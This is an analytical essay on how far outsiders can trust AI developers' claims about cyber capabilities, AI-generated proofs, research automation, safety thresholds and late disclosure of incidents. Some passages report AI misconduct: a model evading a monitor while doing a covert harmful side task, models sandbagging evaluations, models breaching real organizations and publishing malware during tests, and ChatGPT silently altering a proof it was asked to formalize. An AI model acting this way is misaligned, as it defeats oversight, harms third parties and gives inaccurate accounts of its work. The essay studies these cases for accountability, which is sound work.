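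Anthropic also suffered another loss, one it had not chosen. It released two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9 and suspended access to both three days later to comply with US export controls. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), the controls followed a report by Amazon of a weakness in the models' safeguards. Willison quotes a notice that gives July 1 as the date access returned. Nineteen days without two new models is a real loss, but it is only indirect evidence about the April warning, because a loss makes a statement more credible only if the speaker expected it at the time. Still, Anthropic had reason to expect government interest after telling a government that its models could break into every major operating system.

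OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already required stronger safeguards for a model that might be Critical. A low rating would have spared the company that work, so its decision to call Astra Critical is more credible than a claim that a model falls below the threshold. But OpenAI launched Astra 27 days after the first warning and never gave an earlier release date, so outsiders can't tell how long the warning delayed it. OpenAI also had another reason to slow down. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the company's new safeguards both to Astra and to the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. OpenAI also got publicity by giving Axios the August news first and by briefing reporters on the rating in September, two days before the launch.

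### Whether the claim helped the developer and whether it was true

The marketing argument is about why Anthropic issued its warning, and much of it is plausible. Anthropic gained attention and a group of important customers, and the warning supported its case for regulation. None of this shows whether Mythos Preview could attack a network. A company can sincerely fear its model and also enjoy the publicity, or it can exaggerate the danger to get rules that turn out to be needed.

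A developer's motive matters most when its word is the only evidence. Someone who heard Anthropic's announcement on April 7 had good reason to discount it. They had much less reason to after AISI's tests, because Anthropic's motives could not affect whether the simulated attacks succeeded. The claim about exploits held up well, but the claim of a leap in finding flaws remains unproven, as does any suggestion that the model could successfully attack a well-defended company.

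The Critical rating for Astra is still a claim like those made on April 7. OpenAI had some reasons not to give Astra that rating, which counts in the rating's favor, but nobody outside the company has shown that Astra can break into well-protected systems. To test that, an evaluator would need a simulated network with active defenders and a version of Astra without its cyber restrictions. AISI has said it is building such networks.

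## Claims about research done by AI

An evaluator who doubts that a model can attack a network can build a test network and let the model try. A claim that AI has made a discovery can't be tested this way, because a discovery happens only once, often with a model that nobody outside the company can use. Outsiders may still be able to check the discovery itself, most easily in mathematics, where a computer can verify a proof, and less easily in biology. Developers' claims about how much of their own research their AI now does are the hardest to check, but forecasters need this information to estimate how soon AI will speed up its own development.

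### Why a Lean proof needs little trust

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 8, 2026) announced a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, at which point the equations would break down. OpenAI said an unreleased model had proved that it can. The company published a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs.

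In Lean, the author writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A checking program accepts a step only if it follows from the definitions, the basic axioms and the steps before it. An author can leave a gap by typing the keyword "sorry", or add an unproved assumption as a new axiom, but readers can search the code for both. Anyone with a copy of the code can run the checker, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the code or what they hoped to gain.

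A company could announce a false theorem as confidently as a true one, but it could almost never produce a complete Lean proof of a false one, because that would require a bug in the checker. A complete Lean proof is therefore such strong evidence that even a listener who strongly distrusts the company should believe the theorem.

Experts still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the company's claim, because the checker would also accept a proof about an easier equation, whatever its author called it. They have to read the statement and the definitions it relies on, but not the proof, which can be far longer.

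Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he had used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that two organizations that support Lean and its library of mathematics certified the statement and the proof the next day. No person has read the whole argument, but Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the mathematicians used several proof-checkers, so an error could survive only if all of them had bugs.

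OpenAI's October claim about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, took longer to confirm. The company said its model had proved that the theory is mathematically sound, which is one part of another Clay problem. It first gave the proof only to a committee of five physicists. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the committee said on November 10 that it was satisfied the Lean code matched the problem, and published about a million lines of the code. Outsiders would have reason for caution if they had only the committee's word, because OpenAI convened it, but they can now check the code themselves. They still can't read the 1,147-page written proof, which the committee said it did not claim to fully understand.

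### When the code and the paper differ

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper is less well supported than its theorem. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written proof with the Lean code and found that they do not match.

In a simple example, Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT silently corrected the mistake and returned a valid Lean proof. A user who saw that the code passed might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

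The discrepancies in the Navier–Stokes proof are more technical. One step in the paper bounds the size of a function's derivatives, which measure how quickly it changes, using four additional derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean code requires five, so it proves a weaker result than the paper states. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound from the paper's, using a different argument.

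Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean check establishes the theorem but leaves the paper's own argument unverified, which matters to mathematicians who want to reuse one of its intermediate results. They do not say that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI told the newspaper that its models might have found two distinct proofs.

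Human checking has been slower. In September the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News (*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*) that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the 166-page paper. The Clay institute said that month that the problem had "apparently been settled" but that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times. The institute's rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted.

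The theorem is also narrower than a headline might suggest, because in OpenAI's solution an outside force pushes the fluid. The official problem allows this, but the theorem left open whether a fluid can break down without such a force. On November 20, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed to have shown that it can. By late November they had not released a file of numerical data needed to check a key step, so outsiders could not fully verify this stronger claim.

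### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same internal model, covering 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that many of the proofs have Lean versions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have one, and OpenAI acknowledged that the others might contain errors.

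Within a day of publishing the papers, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction on which the other two relied. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims. OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the sign error, but Infobae, citing Scientific American, reports that outside experts found it.

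OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, or about 0.4%. The share containing errors could be higher, because most of the manuscripts had hardly been read. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he considered only seven relevant, and that only one had been formally verified.

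How far to trust the unchecked results also depends on how many problems the model attempted. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* puts the number at roughly 4,000. Suppose, for illustration, that a model solves 300 of 4,000 problems and produces a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the other 3,700. Then 74 of its 374 apparent solutions, about a fifth, would be false, even though the model rarely produced such proofs. Lean would catch all 74, but a busy reader might miss some.

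OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing statistics on the attempts, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and estimates of computing costs. Sutherland wants it to publish the unsolved problems too. That would show mathematicians which problems are hard for the model. OpenAI did not publish its prompts either, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model received.

It is also hard to judge how important the results are. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspected that the model had posed some of the problems itself, because these seemed too specific, or too contrary to what experts believed, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. Correctly answering a question nobody had asked may be interesting, but it is weaker evidence of ability than solving a problem that experts had tried and failed to solve.

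OpenAI had commercial reasons to publish so much at once. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) suggests that results in a subject most people find difficult make the company seem closer to artificial general intelligence, which could help it before its planned stock market listing. This is a reason to discount OpenAI's account of the collection's significance, but not to doubt the proofs verified in Lean.

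### The Erdős problems

A year earlier, OpenAI staff had claimed that GPT-5 solved open problems in mathematics, but there were no new proofs to support the claim. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists many of them on his website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, claimed on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on another eleven. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

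Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. His website marked a problem as open if he personally did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. The researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts.

GPT-5 had found real solutions, but it found them in the existing literature. Weil's words could describe either a successful search or an original proof, and readers naturally assumed he meant a proof. The Decoder writes that one of the researchers, Sébastien Bubeck, knew what GPT-5 had contributed and used the ambiguous phrase anyway. For the others, the simplest explanation is that they misunderstood the word "open", since they would have had little to gain from a deliberate lie if they expected to be caught within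 hours.

Lean would not have prevented this mistake, because a formal proof shows that a theorem is true, and these theorems were true. Only somebody who knew the literature could tell that they weren't new.

The issue came up again with ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026. The company said there had been no progress on the main result of each problem for at least a decade. According to Scientific American, experts found that two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. This time the model had produced new results, so the exaggeration was milder than in 2025.

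### How much of the work the AI did

A valid proof, like a purchase made through Nate's app, doesn't show how much people helped. For Navier–Stokes, readers have to rely on OpenAI's description, which is fairly detailed.

OpenAI ran many groups of AI agents on all the open Clay problems and a few others. After one group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, its researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it, gave them the solution to the related problem, and used Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached its proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

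People therefore chose the problem, shifted resources when an approach looked promising and arranged for groups to share their findings. If this account is accurate, the agents did the mathematics, but under the kind of direction a research manager provides. OpenAI's researchers put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Science News. The result is therefore not evidence that AI can solve such problems cheaply or without supervision.

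The origin of the ideas is also disputed. OpenAI began the project after hearing a rumor that it later traced to Alpöge and Buckmaster, who were working on related equations. They had kept drafts in Codex, and Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on their work. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of their work before it was made public. In its announcement, the company said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It has also said, more strongly, that an internal investigation confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way".

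Outsiders can compare the published proofs, which OpenAI says differ significantly, but they cannot inspect the training data or the investigation. Even if the theorem is certain, they must rely on OpenAI's account of its origin, and OpenAI has an interest in the answer.

### Anthropic's enzyme claim

Biologists have no equivalent of Lean, so they confirm a finding by repeating experiments, which takes materials and time. Even a successful repetition doesn't show who first had the idea.

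On September 23, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A research group in Copenhagen then told the New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

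Both accounts can be true. "Helped discover" covers anything from suggesting the central idea to analyzing data for people who already had it, much as "found solutions" covered both searching and proving. To tell what kind of help Claude gave, an outsider would need to compare what the Copenhagen researchers knew before and after using it. Their notes and the record of their conversations with the model would be better evidence of this than another experiment on the enzymes. Until someone examines such records, the claim is much stronger evidence that Claude is useful to expert biologists than that it makes discoveries by itself.

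### Measures of AI's share of a developer's work

Outsiders often can't see even the results of a developer's internal research. They get a percentage or a milestone that the developer defined and measured itself.

In October 2024, Google said that AI was generating more than a quarter of its new code. That figure measures the volume of code, not the time engineers spent deciding what to build and reviewing and repairing what the AI wrote. A tool that completes lines a programmer has already begun can raise the share without saving much time. A company can also write more code than it needs.

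Anthropic's index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision, is closer to what forecasters want to know. In September 2026 Anthropic put this at 26% for August, up from under 1% in February. The company disclosed that its own models made the ratings. A model might overrate its own contributions, and outsiders can't correct for that without seeing a sample of the work. If Anthropic rated both months the same way, the increase is more informative than the level, because a constant bias would affect both figures. But the index doesn't measure the quality of the work, or whether Anthropic would have done it without Claude.

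In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Defining a task well is often a large part of research, and OpenAI's definition leaves that part to people.

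None of these measures says how much faster research is going. A standard formula from computing, known as Amdahl's law, shows why the difference is so large:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of working time that AI takes over, and s is how many times faster AI does that part. Suppose Anthropic's 26% were a share of working time and Claude did this work instantly. The remaining 74% would take as long as before, so research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to take over at least half of the working time, even if it did that work instantly.

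The real effect could be larger, because Claude may also speed up work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to supervise Claude. Still, the calculation shows that the 26% figure is compatible with Anthropic's separate finding of no sustained twofold acceleration. That finding is less flattering than the index and gets less attention. It is also more credible coming from a company that benefits from seeming to be ahead, although a developer worried about regulation would have a reason to report it too.

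Outsiders have begun to test whether AI can do research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished AI papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers, which GPT-5 had done with the Erdős problems. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

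Two papers are a very small sample, and authors might judge a machine too harshly when it answers their own question differently. Both models are also older than the ones behind the September announcements. But the result fits OpenAI's own definition of its intern, which can carry out a well-defined task while people decide what is worth doing. The result is a reason not to assume that a high share of automated engineering means a high share of automated research.

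### When developers believe their own claims

People who work with AI every day can be wrong about how much it helps them. METR showed this in a 2025 randomized trial. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools for each task. The programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had reduced it by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI.

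These programmers had nothing to sell, and a developer's staff could be just as sincere and just as mistaken when they say that a model has transformed their work. This limits how much an outsider can learn by asking whether a speaker is honest. If programmers are about as likely to report a speedup when there is none as when there is one, their reports are weak evidence of a speedup. The NAD had the same objection to Microsoft's advertising for Copilot, which relied on users' sense of being more productive.

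METR's result is weak evidence about current tools, because the programmers used models from early 2025 and worked on mature projects where AI could not easily improve on their own knowledge. In February 2026 METR reported on a second trial, whose estimates suggested a speedup but were also consistent with no effect. METR thought it likely that AI was helping programmers more than it had a year earlier, but it considered the new data unreliable. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they didn't submit the tasks on which they expected it to help most. A frontier developer trying to measure its own acceleration would have the same difficulty, since it would have to ask some of its researchers to stop using its best model.

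## Claims that a model is safe, and incidents disclosed late

A developer can support a claim that its AI proved a theorem by publishing the proof, but a claim that a model is not dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards has to rest mostly on the model's failures in tests. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed, and the developer usually controls that too.

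### How a developer places a model below a threshold

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies committed to defining the point at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Several did this by setting capability thresholds, although *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk.

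To decide whether a model has reached a threshold, the developer first chooses tests that stand in for the dangerous task, since it can't let the model help build a real weapon. Testers then try to get the model's best performance by giving it suitable instructions, tools and time, which is called elicitation. The developer compares the results with a cut-off, if it has one, and its staff judge from all the evidence whether the model has reached the threshold.

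Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 5.5 could automate AI research shows all four steps. Anthropic (2026) built a test from engineering problems that its own staff had solved, and Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%. The company thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score 85%, and it concluded partly from this evidence that Opus 5.5 was below the threshold.

Any of these steps could be wrong. The problems might not represent research as a whole, or 85% might be too high a cut-off. Better elicitation might raise the score, but it would have to add 29 points to reach the cut-off, far more than a change of harness added in Epoch AI's programming tests. Elicitation would be a much more serious worry if Opus 5.5 had scored 75%.

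Raman and colleagues recommend building a margin of safety into thresholds to allow for such uncertainty. For example, if a developer thought better elicitation could add 15 points to a score, it could apply stronger safeguards at 70% instead of 85%.

### What a failed test shows

A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model that fails a dangerous task might succeed with a better prompt, more time or more attempts. Claude Mythos Preview's performance on AISI's simulated attacks, for example, was still improving when it reached the compute limit.

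Even if the testers' methods are as good as an attacker's, they may simply be unlucky. Suppose a model has a probability p of succeeding in each run, and the runs are independent. The probability that it fails all n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with no successes, at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a model fails all 30 runs, the exact limit is 9.5%, and the rule gives 10%. Testers would need about 300 failures in a row to lower the limit to 1%.

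The true rate could be far below 10%, or zero. But if it were 10%, someone who tried 20 times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts are most worrying for tasks where an attacker can quickly tell whether an attempt worked, such as hacking. In biology, an attacker might need weeks in a laboratory to find out that the model's advice was wrong.

The rule also assumes that runs are independent. If they aren't, a large number of runs can give false comfort. Anthropic tested how well Claude Fable 5.1 resisted attacks while operating a computer, using 14 scenarios and 200 attempts at each. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, each in a different scenario. Attempts at the same scenario test the same weakness, so we learn little from them about how the model would do in a new one. The effective sample size for judging that is closer to 14 than to 2,800, and attacks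 succeeded in two of the 14 scenarios.

More runs can reduce the effect of bad luck, but they do not make up for weak elicitation. Testers who give the model a poor prompt 300 times learn a lot about that prompt but much less about what a skilled attacker could do.

### Why a low score can pay

Near a capability threshold, a high result can oblige the developer to delay a release, restrict its customers or pay for stronger security. If the developer considers only its own costs, a weak test pays when:

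cost of safeguards > probability of exposure × cost of exposure

If safeguards would cost a developer $100 million in delay and lost sales, and being caught running a weak test would cost it $400 million in fines and lost trust, the developer saves money on average by running the weak test as long as the chance of being caught is below 25%. Outside testers with good access raise that chance. This calculation leaves out the damage if somebody uses the model in an attack, and that possible damage gives even a selfish developer a reason to test properly.

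A developer can get a low score without falsifying anything, by stopping testing once the score is comfortably low and looking for faults in the test only when the score is high. Staff with a release date to meet might do this without intending to mislead anyone.

Refusals can also lower a model's score. A model that declines to answer a question about pathogens may get the same mark as one that doesn't know the answer, even though an attacker might persuade the first one to help. Meta had this problem when it tested Llama 3.1 for cybersecurity risks. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta described some of its tests as being without guardrails, but that the models still refused some requests.

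Sandbagging means deliberately arranging a low score. A model can also sandbag by itself, in which case the developer may be deceived too. A motive to sandbag is not evidence that any developer has done so, and intent is hard to prove because neglect or haste can produce the same low score. An outsider who got a much higher score would show that the developer's test was weak, but would still need internal messages or testimony to show that the developer had made it weak on purpose.

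### Opus 5.5 and novel weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower one, CB-1, could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons. Anthropic says in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that a CB-2 model could functionally replace rare expert talent, whose scarcity it considers the main obstacle to developing such weapons.

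In September 2026 Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 had not reached the CB-2 threshold. It reported that the model performed about as well as Mythos 5.1, which it had also placed below the threshold. Experts who tried to use Opus 5.5 for dangerous work found that it still had the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below it. Opus 5.5 struggled to come up with original ideas, sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area did not notice.

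These observations are specific enough that other experts could look for the same faults in the model. Concluding from them that the model is "below CB-2" is a judgment. Anthropic's summary gives no cut-off comparable to the 85% it used for AI research, so a reader can't tell how close the model came or what result would have changed the company's conclusion. Some of the weaknesses also matter less to a team with a few experts, who could catch many of the errors, though such a team would have less need of a model to replace experts.

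The comparison with Mythos 5.1 is only as reliable as the earlier finding, which Anthropic said it held "with some uncertainty". In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had also placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, but warned that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If each model is only a little better than the last, a developer that compares each one only with its predecessor could pass a threshold without noticing.

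Anthropic's verdicts on its smaller models depend on the same finding. It concluded that Claude Haiku 5.5 was below the CB-2 threshold because it performed well below Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, none of which had reached it. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Haiku in this area, without human experts. That is a sensible way to save effort if the larger models are really below the threshold, but a mistake about Opus 5.5 would remove much of the support for the verdict on Haiku.

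The CB-2 finding had less outside confirmation than the finding about AI research. According to its summary, METR's external tests gave results consistent with Anthropic's view that Opus 5.5 could not replace the company's researchers. The summary names no outside body that checked the CB-2 finding. Anthropic (2026) had proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, that governments require developers to use external evaluators when testing for catastrophic risks.

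Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 broader biology safeguards than Opus 5, and these restrict legitimate research as well as dangerous work. The company therefore accepted some of the restrictions that a low rating might have let it avoid, so it had less motive to set the rating too low. The finding deserves more trust than a bare statement that the model is safe, but it is still mainly a judgment by the company that sells the model.

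In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, reviewed the argument with access to non-public material, then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. In the updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

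Readers who saw only the words "very low" would not have known that an outside reviewer found the evidence insufficient. The reviewer's finding does not mean that the risk was high, since a conclusion can be true even when the argument for it is weak. It also does not mean that Anthropic was sandbagging.

### Thresholds that change

A model can also fall below a threshold because the developer changed the threshold. Google DeepMind, for example, had a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, "e.g. 2x" compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. It later replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates" and dropped the number. In its announcement, it said it had sharpened its capability levels.

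This example comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which measured how often developers tell readers about such changes. A safety framework is the document in which a developer sets its thresholds and commits to tests and safeguards. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, 43 documents in all, along with whatever each developer had published to explain its revisions.

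Zhu then traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. He counted a change as material if it altered at least one of six things, such as the commitment's scope, threshold or how strongly it bound the developer. For each material change, he asked whether someone who read only the developer's explanation would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

Developers had published an explanation for eight of the twelve revisions, and those eight contained 392 material changes. xAI made the other four revisions and published no explanation for them.

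| What the developer's explanation told readers | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That the commitment had changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only part of this, such as the type of commitment affected | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

Under Zhu's strict standard, which counts partly explained changes as silent, 64% of the changes were silent. The rate fell to 49% when Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments.

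About three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. By the strict standard, 70% of these changes were silent, compared with 52% of those that strengthened a commitment. OpenAI committed early on to keep enabling external research and government access. The next version kept only a clause that left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and OpenAI's list of twelve changes didn't mention this.

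Anthropic has done more than the other developers to show its revisions. It published a marked-up copy showing every edit for five of the seven revisions to its Responsible Scaling Policy, but not for the largest, from version 2.2 to version 3.0. Zhu found 86 material changes in that revision, and Anthropic's explanation left out 27 of them completely. One of the 27 was the removal of a commitment to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

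These results don't show that developers were hiding anything. Zhu suggests that the people who write the explanations may just be more enthusiastic about what they added. Companies also have good reasons to weaken some commitments, for example if a test turns out to be useless.

The measurements have weaknesses too, since Claude models did much of the coding and no other person coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models checked a sample and often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was fully or only partly announced. The gap between 30% and 64% depends on that distinction. They agreed with Zhu much more closely on whether the explanation mentioned the change at all. The 30% figure is therefore safer to quote, and it is already high for documents that outsiders use to hold developers to their word.

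Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to their frameworks and the direction of each. Until they do, readers who compare a developer's verdicts on two models need to check that it judged both by the same version of its framework.

### Results before and after safeguards

A developer can also call a model safe because it has added safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or using filters to block them. This is different from claiming that the model lacks the capability. Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, want developers to report test results from before and after they apply safeguards. They set out four possible outcomes.

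| Before safeguards | After safeguards | What follows, according to Bowen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Model reliably refuses | Minimal risk, probably even if anyone can download the model |
| No dangerous capability found | Model often complies | Perhaps safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards for its next models |
| Dangerous capability found | Model reliably refuses | Perhaps safe to offer online with restrictions, but not as a download |
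| Dangerous capability found | Model often complies | Not safe to release in any form without stronger safeguards |

A developer that published only the second column could describe the first and third models in the same words. The two models would be equally safe while the safeguards held, but anyone who stole the third model or found a way round its refusals would have a dangerous tool.

Bowen and colleagues reviewed developers' practice in early 2025 and found that few reported results both for a model with safeguards and for a version that seldom refused. OpenAI had reported both for o1. Anthropic had reported results only for a version that seldom refused, and Google only for Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards. Meta publicly described its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 in one sentence, which said that it had not detected a meaningful benefit to malicious users. Outside evaluators mostly tested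 models with safeguards, perhaps because developers gave them access only to those versions.

Some practices have since improved. Anthropic says it ran its threshold tests on Opus 5.5 without the extra safeguards in its products. It also published results for attacks on Fable 5.1 with and without the extra safeguards, and attackers succeeded in 0.07% of attempts in both cases. Readers can see that the model's own resistance accounted for the low success rate, and that the test provided no evidence that the extra safeguards helped.

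The difference can also be large. Anthropic tested whether Opus 5.5 could secretly carry out a harmful side task while another AI system monitored it. The monitor almost always caught Opus 5.5 when it could read the model's reasoning, but without that access, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time on one test. Anthropic's monitoring reads the reasoning in practice, so the first result is the relevant one today, but the second shows how much the company depends on being able to read it.

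One objection to publishing results from tests run without safeguards is that criminals could use them to learn which models are worth stealing. Bowen and colleagues would let developers keep sensitive details from the public, but would require them to give approved government bodies the results both with and without safeguards.

### Late detection and withholding

Test results with safeguards apply only where the safeguards are running. In May 2025, Anthropic released its first models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations with the models from then until April 2026. Contractors probably pose less of a risk than the general public, but the risk in their conversations depended on what the models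 could do without filters.

Anthropic disclosed this on August 14, 2026, in its second Risk Report. A blog post on that document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that the company had not noticed the gap earlier and that it retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". Anthropic had published its first Risk Report in February, while the filters were still off for contractors. That report therefore understated the risk, even if everyone who worked on it believed it.

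Judging a late disclosure requires knowing when the incident happened, when the company discovered it and when the company told the public. The time before discovery is a delay in detection. Only the time between discovery and disclosure can be withholding, and a company may have good reasons for some of that delay, such as fixing the fault before attackers hear of it.

The gap in the filters went undetected for most or all of the eleven months. Anthropic disclosed it in August, four months after it ended in April. If Anthropic discovered the gap in April and closed it at once, it withheld the information from the public for those four months. If it found the gap later, while preparing the Risk Report, it withheld the information for less time but took longer to detect the gap.

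Anthropic's other late disclosure that summer was about its models attacking real organizations. On July 30 the company said that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic said the breaches happened because it had misconfigured the tests.

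At least three months therefore passed between the first of these tests and the disclosure. That interval alone doesn't show that Anthropic withheld anything, because a company that believes its test is isolated from the internet may not look for victims outside it. OpenAI, too, didn't learn that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face until after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. But slow detection only partly excuses a company that claims its models are under control, because that claim implies the company would notice if they weren't.

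In July, in the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rated the risk that the model would act in ways the company did not intend as "very low". In August it raised its estimate of this risk to "low", citing the recently disclosed breaches. The breaches went back to April, so the July rating was too confident, whether or not the people who wrote it knew about them.

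## Anthropic's share prospectus and the legal cost of false statements

When Anthropic decided it had rated a risk too low, it could correct the rating in its next report. A false statement in the document a company uses to sell shares is harder to undo, because buyers can sue for their losses. Anthropic made such a document, a registration statement on Form S-1, public on October 26, 2026. A company must file one with the SEC before it first sells shares to the public. Its main part, the prospectus, describes the business and its risks to investors.

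The registration statement took effect on November 18, the day Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the company's seven founders sold more than 23 million of these shares, worth nearly $2 billion. They therefore had a large personal interest in how investors received the prospectus.

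### Liability under Section 11

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares issued under a registration statement sue if it misstated a material fact or left out one that investors needed to avoid being misled. Unlike in most fraud suits, they don't have to prove a guilty state of mind. The company has very few defenses if the statement was false and material. Its directors, the executives who signed and the banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they show they investigated with reasonable care. Bankers and lawyers therefore have reasons of their own to check a prospectus that they don't have to check a blog post.

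A buyer's damages are roughly the price paid, capped at the offer price, minus the sale price or, if the buyer still holds the shares, their value at the time of the suit. The company owes less if it can prove that something other than the false statement caused the fall. Anthropic's shares closed at about $97 on their first day, but cash.ch's *Anthropic auf Rekordhoch* reports that they fell to just under $74 the following week. Someone who bought at $83 and sold at that low lost about $9 a share. Even if Anthropic had made a false statement, it could have argued that a general fall in AI stocks caused that loss. By early December the shares were almost 50% above the offer price, so investors who had kept them had no loss to sue over.

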